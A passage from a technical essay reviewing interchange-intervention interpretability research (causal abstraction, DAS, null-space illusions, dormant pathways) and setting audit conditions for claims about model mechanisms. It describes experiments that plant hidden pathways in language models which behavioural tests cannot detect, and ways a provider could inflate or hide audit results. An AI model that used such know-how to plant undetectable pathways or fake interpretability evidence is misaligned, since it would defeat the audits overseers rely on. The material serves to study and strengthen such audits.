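The equation alone permits strange state maps, so researchers add conditions. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and its value depends only on that group. The groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

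*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. Two neurons handle the first pair. One computes the first object's value minus the second's, the other computes the reverse, and negative results become zero. The two neurons are equal exactly when the objects match, so together they represent the variable "the first pair matches".

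Trained networks are seldom so tidy. Earlier work found no constructive abstraction in a network trained on this task, but did find the expected variables after rotating the activations. A distributed abstraction allows for this in the same way as DAS. The experimenter converts the activations to new coordinates, makes the swap there, and converts back with the inverse function. DAS gets the new coordinates by a rotation, but the definition of a distributed abstraction accepts any reversible function, however complicated. This function is now the main part of the alignment map.

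At full strength, both versions require agreement under every possible intervention on the algorithm. Nobody can test that, because there are far too many interventions and the sets of them are hard to analyse. The input-restricted version counts only values that the model computes on some real input, possibly after an earlier swap. Practitioners typically use this version, and it is the only one a swap test can address, because a swap copies its activation from a real run. The restriction applies to the transplanted value but not to the resulting state, which combines that value with the rest of the base run and may be one that no input produces. A swap can therefore activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs do not use.

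### A reversible map that supplies the answer

A reversible map cannot add or lose information about the state it translates, but another example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows that reversibility is still a weak safeguard.

The natural algorithm for hierarchical equality computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A different circuit records whether the first pair matches in D₁, then computes the final answer, D₂, from all four objects in a single step and outputs it. This circuit never compares the second pair separately, and D₁ has no influence on its output.

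The circuit still counts as implementing the algorithm under a reversible translation. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be true whenever D₁ and D₂ agree. This gives the right value for B₂ on every input. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too.

Suppose that in the base input the first pair matches and the second does not, so D₁ is true and D₂ is false. In the source input, the first pair does not match. Swapping in the source value makes B₁ false, while B₂ stays false. To return to the circuit's own variables, the inverse map has to set D₂ to true, because B₁ and B₂ are now equal. The circuit then outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts, and its output matches the prediction for every other pair of inputs too. But the inverse map, not the circuit, combined B₁ with B₂ and wrote the result into D₂.

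### The theorem and its five assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of all texts and of all digital images.
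2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer retains complete information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers have this property with probability 1, if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the remaining layers give that answer without a tie. Some language models have tokens that they can never output, but other researchers have found this to be rare in practice.
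4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, one can choose a map that gives each activation vector a unique number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input. In the addition network, for example, the experimenter picks one coordinate to stand for S. Its value on the source (4, 7, 4) identifies that input, so the experimenter can look up S = 11.

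After the swap, that coordinate holds the serial number of (4, 7, 4), and a spare coordinate still holds that of (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can still choose which activation vector the inverse map returns for it. The combination identifies both inputs, and so determines the algorithm's prediction, 14. By the third assumption, some activation vectors lead the remaining layers to output 14. There are uncountably many of them, so we can always pick an unused one, which keeps the map reversible. We then do the same for each remaining combination.

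The proof does not depend on how the network adds. Suppose someone claims instead that the network first computes a + c and then adds b. For the same two inputs, this algorithm predicts 8 + 2 = 10, and the same construction produces a map under which the network outputs 10.

The fifth assumption matters most to an auditor. Behavioural testing already shows whether a network solves the task. If the other four assumptions hold and the map is unrestricted, any network that passes the behavioural test will also pass the swap test for any proposed algorithm, so the swap test adds no evidence.

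The proof depends on infinitely precise numbers. Computers often store an activation in 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values, so one coordinate could not hold a different serial number for every possible prompt. Without the experiments, a sceptic could therefore dismiss the theorem as irrelevant in practice.

### Passing the test without the ability

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps by gradient descent, as in DAS, and scored them on pairs held out from training. They compared three families of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the experimenter only searches for the best ones to swap. The linear maps are the kind DAS uses. The non-linear maps are reversible neural networks, which they could make more powerful by adding or widening layers.

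Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer for the two algorithms that compare pairs of objects. This agrees with the original DAS experiments, and a researcher might conclude that the comparisons are easiest to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map.

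They then tried an untrained network of the same kind, with random weights. It had learned nothing about comparing objects, and guessing gives about 50% because the task has only two answers. With the most powerful map, the best of five runs still reached an IIA of over 80%.

The second task was indirect object identification, a standard test case in language model research. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABBA, as in this example, or ABAB. If a swap replaces this value with the one from an ABAB sentence, the algorithm predicts "Kristi".

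Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, but non-linear maps at the middle layer could align the algorithm with every model, including the 31-million and 70-million models that failed. Alignment was perfect or nearly perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The two small models aligned less well after training than before it, perhaps because late training had made the information in their activations harder for the map to extract.

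None of these incapable models meets the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them, but the explanation is probably similar. In an ordinary run, the inverse of the alignment map undoes it, so the map has no effect and an untrained model keeps giving wrong answers. After a swap, the inverse map receives a new combination of coordinates and can return activations that lead to the right answer, which means the map is solving the task in the swapped runs.

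This suggests that an IIA well above the model's own accuracy is an easily checked warning sign. A small excess is harder to interpret. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy too, and Sutter and colleagues take this to mean that even a linear map may learn some of the task.

### Why linear maps do better, and what they may miss

The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. IIA with linear maps followed a similar trend to the model's performance and came close to perfect only when training was complete. With an eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. The linear maps' scores changed as the model learned the task, so they at least partly reflect what the model can do. An auditor cannot use the eight-layer map's score to determine whether the model had learned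 to use word order, because that score did not change with learning.

In between, maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training advanced, and a four-layer map's alignment dipped at step 1,000. There is no obvious point at which a map becomes too powerful. Once researchers stop requiring maps to be linear, they have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful probe can memorise what it is supposed to detect. They proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe could memorise or how long a description it needed, but never settled on one.

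The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, because a rotation cannot send each combination of coordinates wherever the experimenter likes. It doesn't apply to whole-state swaps either, since they involve no fitted map. This is a good reason to prefer simple maps, but it doesn't show that a model stores its variables linearly. A linear search may miss a variable that is stored nonlinearly.

The evidence on how often this happens is disputed. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a linear subspace swap can replace the whole two-dimensional plane containing a circle, so the days-of-the-week example is only weak evidence against linear swaps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although they cite a small recurrent network that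 does.

The risk of missing a variable matters most for claims of absence. A provider who wants to show that a hiring model does not use an applicant's sex benefits from a weak map, because a weak map is more likely to miss the variable. A failed search is therefore poor evidence of absence unless the same search reliably finds the variable in models known to use it. With a strong enough map, however, the experimenter may find almost anything, including a variable that the model never uses.

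### An old argument about walls and word processors

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised this problem. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, the claim that an object runs a program is trivial. Searle's example was a wall, whose molecules pass through a long series of states. If we label those states with the successive states of a word processor, the wall counts as running the word processor.

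David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must correspond to the parts of the computation and stand in the same causal relations. The wall fails this condition because altering the part that supposedly stores a letter does not produce the change the program predicts. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's condition precise, and swaps test it. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument because every algorithm still fits even when the network has parts and the interventions have the right effects.

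In response, they accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map provides real control. For any change to the algorithm's variables, it specifies a manipulation of the network that produces the predicted result, and each variable can be manipulated without changing the others. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is explanatory. A good explanation should help predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training.

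They illustrate this with a child who solves hierarchical equality problems with shapes and faces. If the child uses the general algorithm and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should manage a version with shapes and arrows. Failure would show that the child's ability was narrower. Such predictions work only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something the system uses on new cases. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this correspondence. As evidence that better maps can give one, they cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on task variants where other prediction methods could fail. For the price task that Alpaca solved, one such variant would give the amounts in Turkish lira.

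Geiger, Harding and Icard do not say which maps to allow. They consider restricting them by "naturalness" or by an independent theory of representation, and conclude that the right restriction will probably depend on the kind of system and task.

### How far the replies succeed

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a map exists. They describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting, and say the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs.

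The point about learning is a weak defence of existing practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required interventions. That matches the results for only one of the algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried, a strange one that copies the first object and then does everything else in a single step. That algorithm scored near 50% with every family of map. For the more natural algorithms, reversible networks learned the maps very well, even on models with random weights.

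The point about unseen inputs is much stronger. In the main experiments, the held-out prompts differed from the training prompts but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues gave the training and test sets entirely different names, the learned map failed, with low IIA. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than their order, which the ordinary held-out set did not reveal.

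Generalisation therefore seems to separate contrived maps from better ones, though this is one experiment on one task. Agreement under swaps is weak evidence if a flexible map produced it, and most of the evidence comes from agreement on inputs unlike those used to fit the map. Nobody has established how unlike they must be. A provider could add the new names to the training data and refit the map, and the auditor would then have to vary something else. The theorem holds for all texts at once, so in principle no finite set of test prompts could rule out a contrived map. Agreement on each new kind of input only makes it less likely that gradient descent would have found one.

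A failure on new inputs is also ambiguous. The map may be overfitted to its training pairs, or it may describe the model correctly on those inputs while the model uses another mechanism for the new ones. Either way, the provider has to withdraw or narrow the claim, so the auditor can act on the result without knowing which explanation is correct.

The concession about control is less useful to auditors than to philosophers, because an auditor usually wants to know what a model will do when nobody is intervening on it. The circuit with the idle variable D₁ is perfectly controllable under its translation, but someone who took the translation to describe how the circuit normally works would think it makes a comparison that never takes place.

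### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for networks small enough to allow it. They found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that a single algorithm could align with different parts of it.

Some of the algorithms that fit a network are only coarser versions of others, which is harmless. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that every constructive abstraction comes from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They also note that an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction, so any detailed algorithm that fits can be reduced to coarser ones that fit too. In hierarchical equality, for example,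 dropping B₂ from the full algorithm gives one that computes only B₁ and leaves the rest to the final step. The coarsest algorithm has no intermediate variables and fits every network that gives the right answers.

This provides at least part of a rule for two laboratories that find different algorithms in the same model. If dropping or merging turns one algorithm into the other, both reports can be true, and the more detailed one gives more information. The two algorithms that succeeded on Alpaca are related in this way, but "first a + b, then c" and "first b + c, then a" are not, because neither is a coarser version of the other. If both of these appear to pass, the laboratories should look for input pairs on which their predictions differ, and check whether the fitting produced one of the results.

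A harder problem arises when no simple algorithm fits perfectly. Suppose a network follows the natural algorithm for hierarchical equality except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that one can always write a second algorithm that includes this exception. The second algorithm fits better and, strictly speaking, is the one the network implements. But the first is simpler and may predict more, and only the first lets us say the network made a mistake about those objects. Auditors also have reason to keep the simple algorithm, because they can't find faults by comparing a network with an algorithm that includes every error as a special case.

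Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), made this trade-off measurable. They allowed a network to follow different simple algorithms on different inputs, and tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model, after training it further on two toy tasks. Combinations of algorithms described the model more accurately than single algorithms did, and IIA fell as the algorithms had to explain more inputs. A provider could exploit this by reporting a high IIA only for the inputs on which its algorithm works. An IIA of 0.98 therefore means little without the share of inputs that the claim covers and a rule for identifying those inputs that does not rely on the swap results.

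### Conditions on the alignment map

Before anyone runs a swap for an audit, the provider should state which family of maps it will use and why. For a whole-state swap, one sentence is enough. For linear maps, the provider needs some reason to think that this model stores this variable linearly, which Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. For a non-linear map, the justification should be much stronger, and the report should show how IIA changes as the map becomes more complex. The provider has to fix the family in advance because if it can switch from linear maps to an eight-layer one after a disappointing result, it can probably get any score it wants. Learning directions within the fixed family still inflates the score, so that needs separate checks.

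The provider should then repeat the entire search on an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights, using the same input pairs and number of attempts. Untrained transformers retain practically all the information in their inputs but have no learned mechanism, so their score shows what the map can achieve from that information alone. If the trained model scores 0.95 and the untrained one 0.60, training has made a large difference. If both score 0.95, the result is worthless as evidence of a mechanism. This control takes little compute compared with training a model, so providers have no good excuse for leaving it out.

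The untrained-model control can miss some misleading results. A trained model that solves the task by a different algorithm has much richer internal structure than random weights do, and the map may exploit that structure. Training can also lower a score, as it did in the small Pythia models, so the untrained score is not a strict minimum. The control is therefore best treated as a test that can disqualify a result but not confirm it.

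The test inputs should include at least one kind that was not used to fit the map. For indirect object identification, this meant new names. For a model that compares prices, it could mean a new currency, and for a hiring model, CVs from an occupation that the provider did not use. As with the test pairs, the auditor should choose the new kind only after the provider has fixed the map. The claim must still cover this kind, and the model must perform the task correctly on it, since otherwise a low IIA could reflect the model's ordinary errors.

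The report should name rival algorithms and give their scores on the same pairs, using the same family of maps and the same search effort. Otherwise, a rival may fail only because its maps or search were too limited. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their copying algorithm scored near 50% only because their maps lacked capacity, since the activations seemed to contain the first object's identity. The rivals should include the algorithm a sceptical engineer would consider most likely, and someone other than the provider should have the right to add to the list.

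## Experiments in which the true mechanism is known

Measuring a swap procedure's error rate requires trained models with a known mechanism, since an untrained-model control does not give that rate. Nobody knows the complete mechanism of a large language model, so researchers have to build a known part into the model themselves.

Researchers can write the weights of a small network by hand, as in the hierarchical equality example, so that every unit has a known role. But such a network may have little in common with a trained model. Tracr (2023) produces compiled transformers with known mechanisms, and InterpBench (2024) consists of semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits (the parts of a network that carry out given tasks). Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted small extra pathways in pretrained language models and left the rest unchanged. This preserves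 the computation of a real model, but the experimenters know less about it. They can tell whether a swap relied on a planted pathway, but if it didn't, they don't know what it relied on.

### A swap that works through an idle unit

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the reason for planting such pathways, using a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x.

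In ordinary runs, only the third unit affects the output. The first unit varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, and the second has a large output weight but is always 0.

With x = 1 as the base input and x = 5 as the source input, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the diagonal of the first two units replaces their sum and leaves their difference alone. The sum rises from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, so the units become 3 and 2. The hidden state is then (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

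| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the first and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the diagonal of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping activations along the diagonal gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Yet swapping both units completely has no effect. The diagonal swap uses information about the input from the first unit to push the second unit, a dormant pathway, to a value it never takes in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call it an interpretability illusion to conclude from such a swap that the diagonal carries the input.

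They concede that the labels in this example are somewhat artificial. Rotating the three coordinates can make the diagonal the ordinary route and the other directions the idle ones. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, making the explanation much less natural.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a block that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 small, the MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, then compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore cannot affect the output, like the first unit in the toy network. Such directions make up the null space.

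Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification, where the model has to continue a sentence with the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look in that MLP's hidden vector for a single direction that carries the order of the names. They tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

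The effect is measured by the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the model's odds for the right name over the wrong one. It averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A fall of 100% would mean that the model on average no longer prefers the right name. Swapping along the DAS direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but swapping the whole MLP vector increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the DAS direction that lies in the null space shrank the reduction from 46.7% to 13.5%. The null-space part alone had no effect.

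A DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 behaved quite differently. Swapping along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and swapping along only the part that the most relevant later attention heads read reduced it by 127.5%. Swapping the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6%, so all three interventions had similar effects.

Two further results cast doubt on the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned. They also fitted directions in the larger GPT-2 XL to change its factual answers, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the null-space part was removed.

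### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers behind DAS rejected this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider such directions discoveries about how networks represent things. Real inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some in the null space, and Wu and colleagues see no reason for a faithful direction to avoid those.

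They apply the null-space test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone accepts as the real route. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, they calculate that swapping along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the accepted route is also an illusion.

The result depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues use the remainder at its original length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define the swap along a direction of length 1. If the remainder is stretched to length 1, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that stretching would make the third unit look worse, but in this calculation it makes the unit look better.

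This doesn't fix the test, because the suspicious diagonal also gives 5 with stretching and 2.6 without it. Both versions treat the two directions alike, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot distinguish them in this network. This happens because the network has a single output, so the remainders left by the two directions differ only in length. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, and different directions can leave remainders that differ in more than length, so the toy calculation is weak evidence about the GPT-2 result.

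Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The MLP direction made the model give the other name in only 4.2% of swaps, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the ordinary sentences. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and their own attempt gave similar results, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate a swap's effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same.

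In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This tests only the algorithm "return the answer from the source input". Wu and colleagues rightly object that DAS, like any fitted method, needs many training examples and separate test examples.

Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure by arguing that a model often spreads a signal over several components. One component with an effect of nearly 50% may not change the answer, but three together would. This justifies measuring partial effects, but not treating one as proof of a mechanism. An assessor who accepted the MLP direction's 46.7% reduction in logit difference as evidence could easily have been misled, whereas requiring a high IIA would have ruled that direction out.

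Neither side could show whether the MLP takes part in the task. It might contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they expect to find such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and it is implausible that all of those layers take part. But they admit it is hard even to define the true explanation for a model like GPT-2.

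### Swapped states that no input produces

The diagonal swap leaves the toy network in the state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. Satchel Grant and three colleagues at Stanford study how common such states are in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A swap that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, given enough pairs, swapping coordinates will produce states outside the natural set unless that set is a box aligned with the coordinates.

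They also measured the divergence in practice for three methods, including the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca. For all three, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other. A whole-state swap avoids this divergence at the swapped site because it inserts a state that the source input produced.

A swap that moves activations outside their natural distribution is often harmless. If the change lies in the null space of the next step, the network computes the same result as it would have without the swap. The same applies if later layers use only the sign of a number and the swap changes only its size. The swap may then combine two values that never occurred together before, without affecting the behaviour.

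The harmful divergences are those that activate a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a method that adds the average difference between two classes to a state instead of copying from a source. Their network answers "A" if any of three units is positive. The third unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is zero for all four natural states of the network. One natural state of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the average difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding them gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The answer changes from "B" to "A", as the experimenter wanted, but only because of a unit that is inactive in every natural example of class A.

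A swap may also look harmless on the tested inputs but change the behaviour on others. In an extended version of the same network, an additional number represents the context. When that number is between 0.75 and 1, the altered state makes the network give a third answer, "C", which it would normally give only when the number is above 1. Ruling out such cases would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

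Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a company claims only that it can steer a model's output along a certain direction, how the steering works matters little. But if it claims that the model uses this direction when nobody intervenes, steering that succeeds through a dormant pathway is no evidence for that claim.

Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence by adding a term to DAS training. The term pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states that have the same values of the variables. On Alpaca, giving this term a small weight brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. They caution that this does not rule out dormant pathways, and they found no general way to tell harmful divergences from harmless ones.

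### Planting a pathway

Liu and Chen made this question testable in a September 2026 preprint. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that".

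A planted unit reads one direction of the state in a later layer and outputs

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where x is the state, u is the direction and b is a threshold slightly above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reaches on any benchmark prompt. If the prompts give values of up to 2.0 and the threshold is 2.3, the unit outputs zero on all of them. A swap that pushes the value to 3.0 makes it output 0.7. Each model received 24 such units at a time, calibrated so that a modest overshoot would noticeably shift the answer. Behavioural testing on the benchmark prompts cannot find them, because the model's decisions stay the same.

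In three of the four designs, a planted pathway is visible in single units. It either consists of new units that are normally silent, drives one existing neuron outside its usual range, or drives 64 existing neurons outside theirs. In the fourth design, the hardest, the pathway spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its range on ordinary prompts, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

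Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they can label every intervention. An intervention that produces the predicted answer only when the pathways are on is a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 928 configurations, each a combination of model, task, site, pathway design and random seed, with 1,405,500 interventions in total.

### Distance from natural states

One possible way to detect wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the swapped state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen evaluated this and other detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two genuine successes score 0.7 and 0.2, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the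 four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector usually gives genuine successes the higher suspicion scores.

The AUROCs of two simple distance measures never exceeded 0.62 on either task. On the gender task, they were between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway design, so successes through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to set off a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

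Distance measures also flag too many harmless divergences. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful divergences. At those thresholds, the distance measures flagged 93% to almost 100% of the harmless ones.

These results count against a function in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The function measures the Mahalanobis distance of a swapped state from natural ones, which gives more weight to directions in which natural states vary little. If the state is far away, the function labels the divergence harmless when the effect on the score is small and pernicious when it is large. But a successful swap should have a large effect, so the function will tend to flag genuine successes that lie far from natural states and miss successes that work through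 the wrong mechanism but lie close to them. In Liu and Chen's experiments, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance among successful interventions also varied between 0.28 and 0.82, so an assessor should not rely on the function's labels.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen therefore test what happens after the swap. They record the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that give the same answer as the swapped run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the swapped run and force every neuron to stay within its range. If the answer depends on unnatural activity in single neurons, it should lose support. The score is

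$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{m_{\text{typical}}}$$

where m is the margin by which the swapped run favours its answer over the alternative, $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the margin for the same answer after clamping, and $m_{\text{typical}}$ is the median margin in natural runs. HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If clamping reduces a margin of 4 to −1 and a typical margin is 2.5, the score is 2. The test needs only the model and natural prompts, so an assessor could run it without knowing where any dormant pathways are.

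When planted pathways were visible in single units, the clamping test had AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00 across all models. It did better than measuring only how unusual the later activity was, which gave AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.94, because unusual activity does not always influence the answer. In the synthetic network, the clamping test raised no false alarms about harmless divergence when set to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

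These good results are not very surprising, because the test searches for neurons outside their range and Liu and Chen built these pathways to push neurons outside that range. They describe the three designs as sanity checks.

When every neuron stayed within its range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. On GPT-2 it was 0.94 for verbs and 0.54 for gender. A refined version first moves the later activity towards combinations seen in similar natural runs. It reached 0.73 to 0.85 on the two Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task and 0.57 on GPT-2's. A dormant pathway that resulted from training could also keep every neuron within its range, so passing the clamping test does not rule one out.

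The figures are also fairly unstable. They are averages of AUROCs from separate configurations, and when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, the clamping test's scores for the visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. When they reran one configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes dropped from 246 to 66, the clamping test's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and one other detector's fell by 0.21. A laboratory wanting to use this test would first have to measure how much its results vary between machines.

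### What DAS does with a planted pathway

DAS may select a dormant pathway if that pathway is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen fitted DAS directions on models with planted pathways and counted the successes that were pathway-dominated, meaning the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin. The table gives ranges across the three designs that are visible in single units.

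| Model | Gender: swaps that succeeded | Gender: share of successes dominated by pathways | Verbs: swaps that succeeded | Verbs: share of successes dominated by pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87–91% | 90–95% | 62–69% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78% | 81–91% | 72–76% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85% | 86–97% | 67–72% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39% | 95–100% | 30–38% | 47–76% |

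On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes were pathway-dominated. The GPT-2 results are the most worrying for an assessor. With normally silent units, DAS succeeded on 91% of the swaps, so a test with a pass mark of 0.90 would have accepted this direction as part of the model's ordinary mechanism, even though about 90% of the successes were pathway-dominated.

The verb task shows that DAS doesn't always rely mainly on the planted route. Liu and Chen attribute the low shares on GPT-2 to a strong natural signal, which leaves DAS little to gain from using another. By this explanation, DAS is least trustworthy where the model's own mechanism is weak or hard to reach.

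To test the extreme case, they barred DAS from the directions that seemed to carry the genuine signal. On GPT-2's gender task, it still succeeded on 12–26% of the swaps with visible pathways, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated. An experimenter who searches at the wrong site may similarly get successful swaps without access to the genuine signal.

They also tried to remedy this on GPT-2 by penalizing unnatural activity in later layers while DAS was fitting its direction. On the gender task, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, and the pathway-dominated share fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied on visible planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps DAS choose the genuine mechanism, but does little if DAS can't find that mechanism.

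### Models with nothing planted

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't establish how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and counted the successes that scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary interventions, including whole-state swaps and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of the successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models scored above 1, and none did in Qwen.

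When DAS could not use the main directions of natural variation, only Qwen produced successes above the threshold. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes exceeded it with one of these directions excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. All of those above the threshold occurred at the last token position in layer 20. This share of about 30% may reflect real dormant pathways, but nobody can switch them off to check. Clamping can also overstate the dependence if later layers react to the clamping. Under the same restriction, none of Pythia-6.9B's 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold.

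The low figures give only limited support to Wu and colleagues, who doubted that the problem was serious in practice. Liu and Chen made all their swaps in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already predicted fewer illusions, and did not test the hidden vectors of MLPs, where the original dispute arose.

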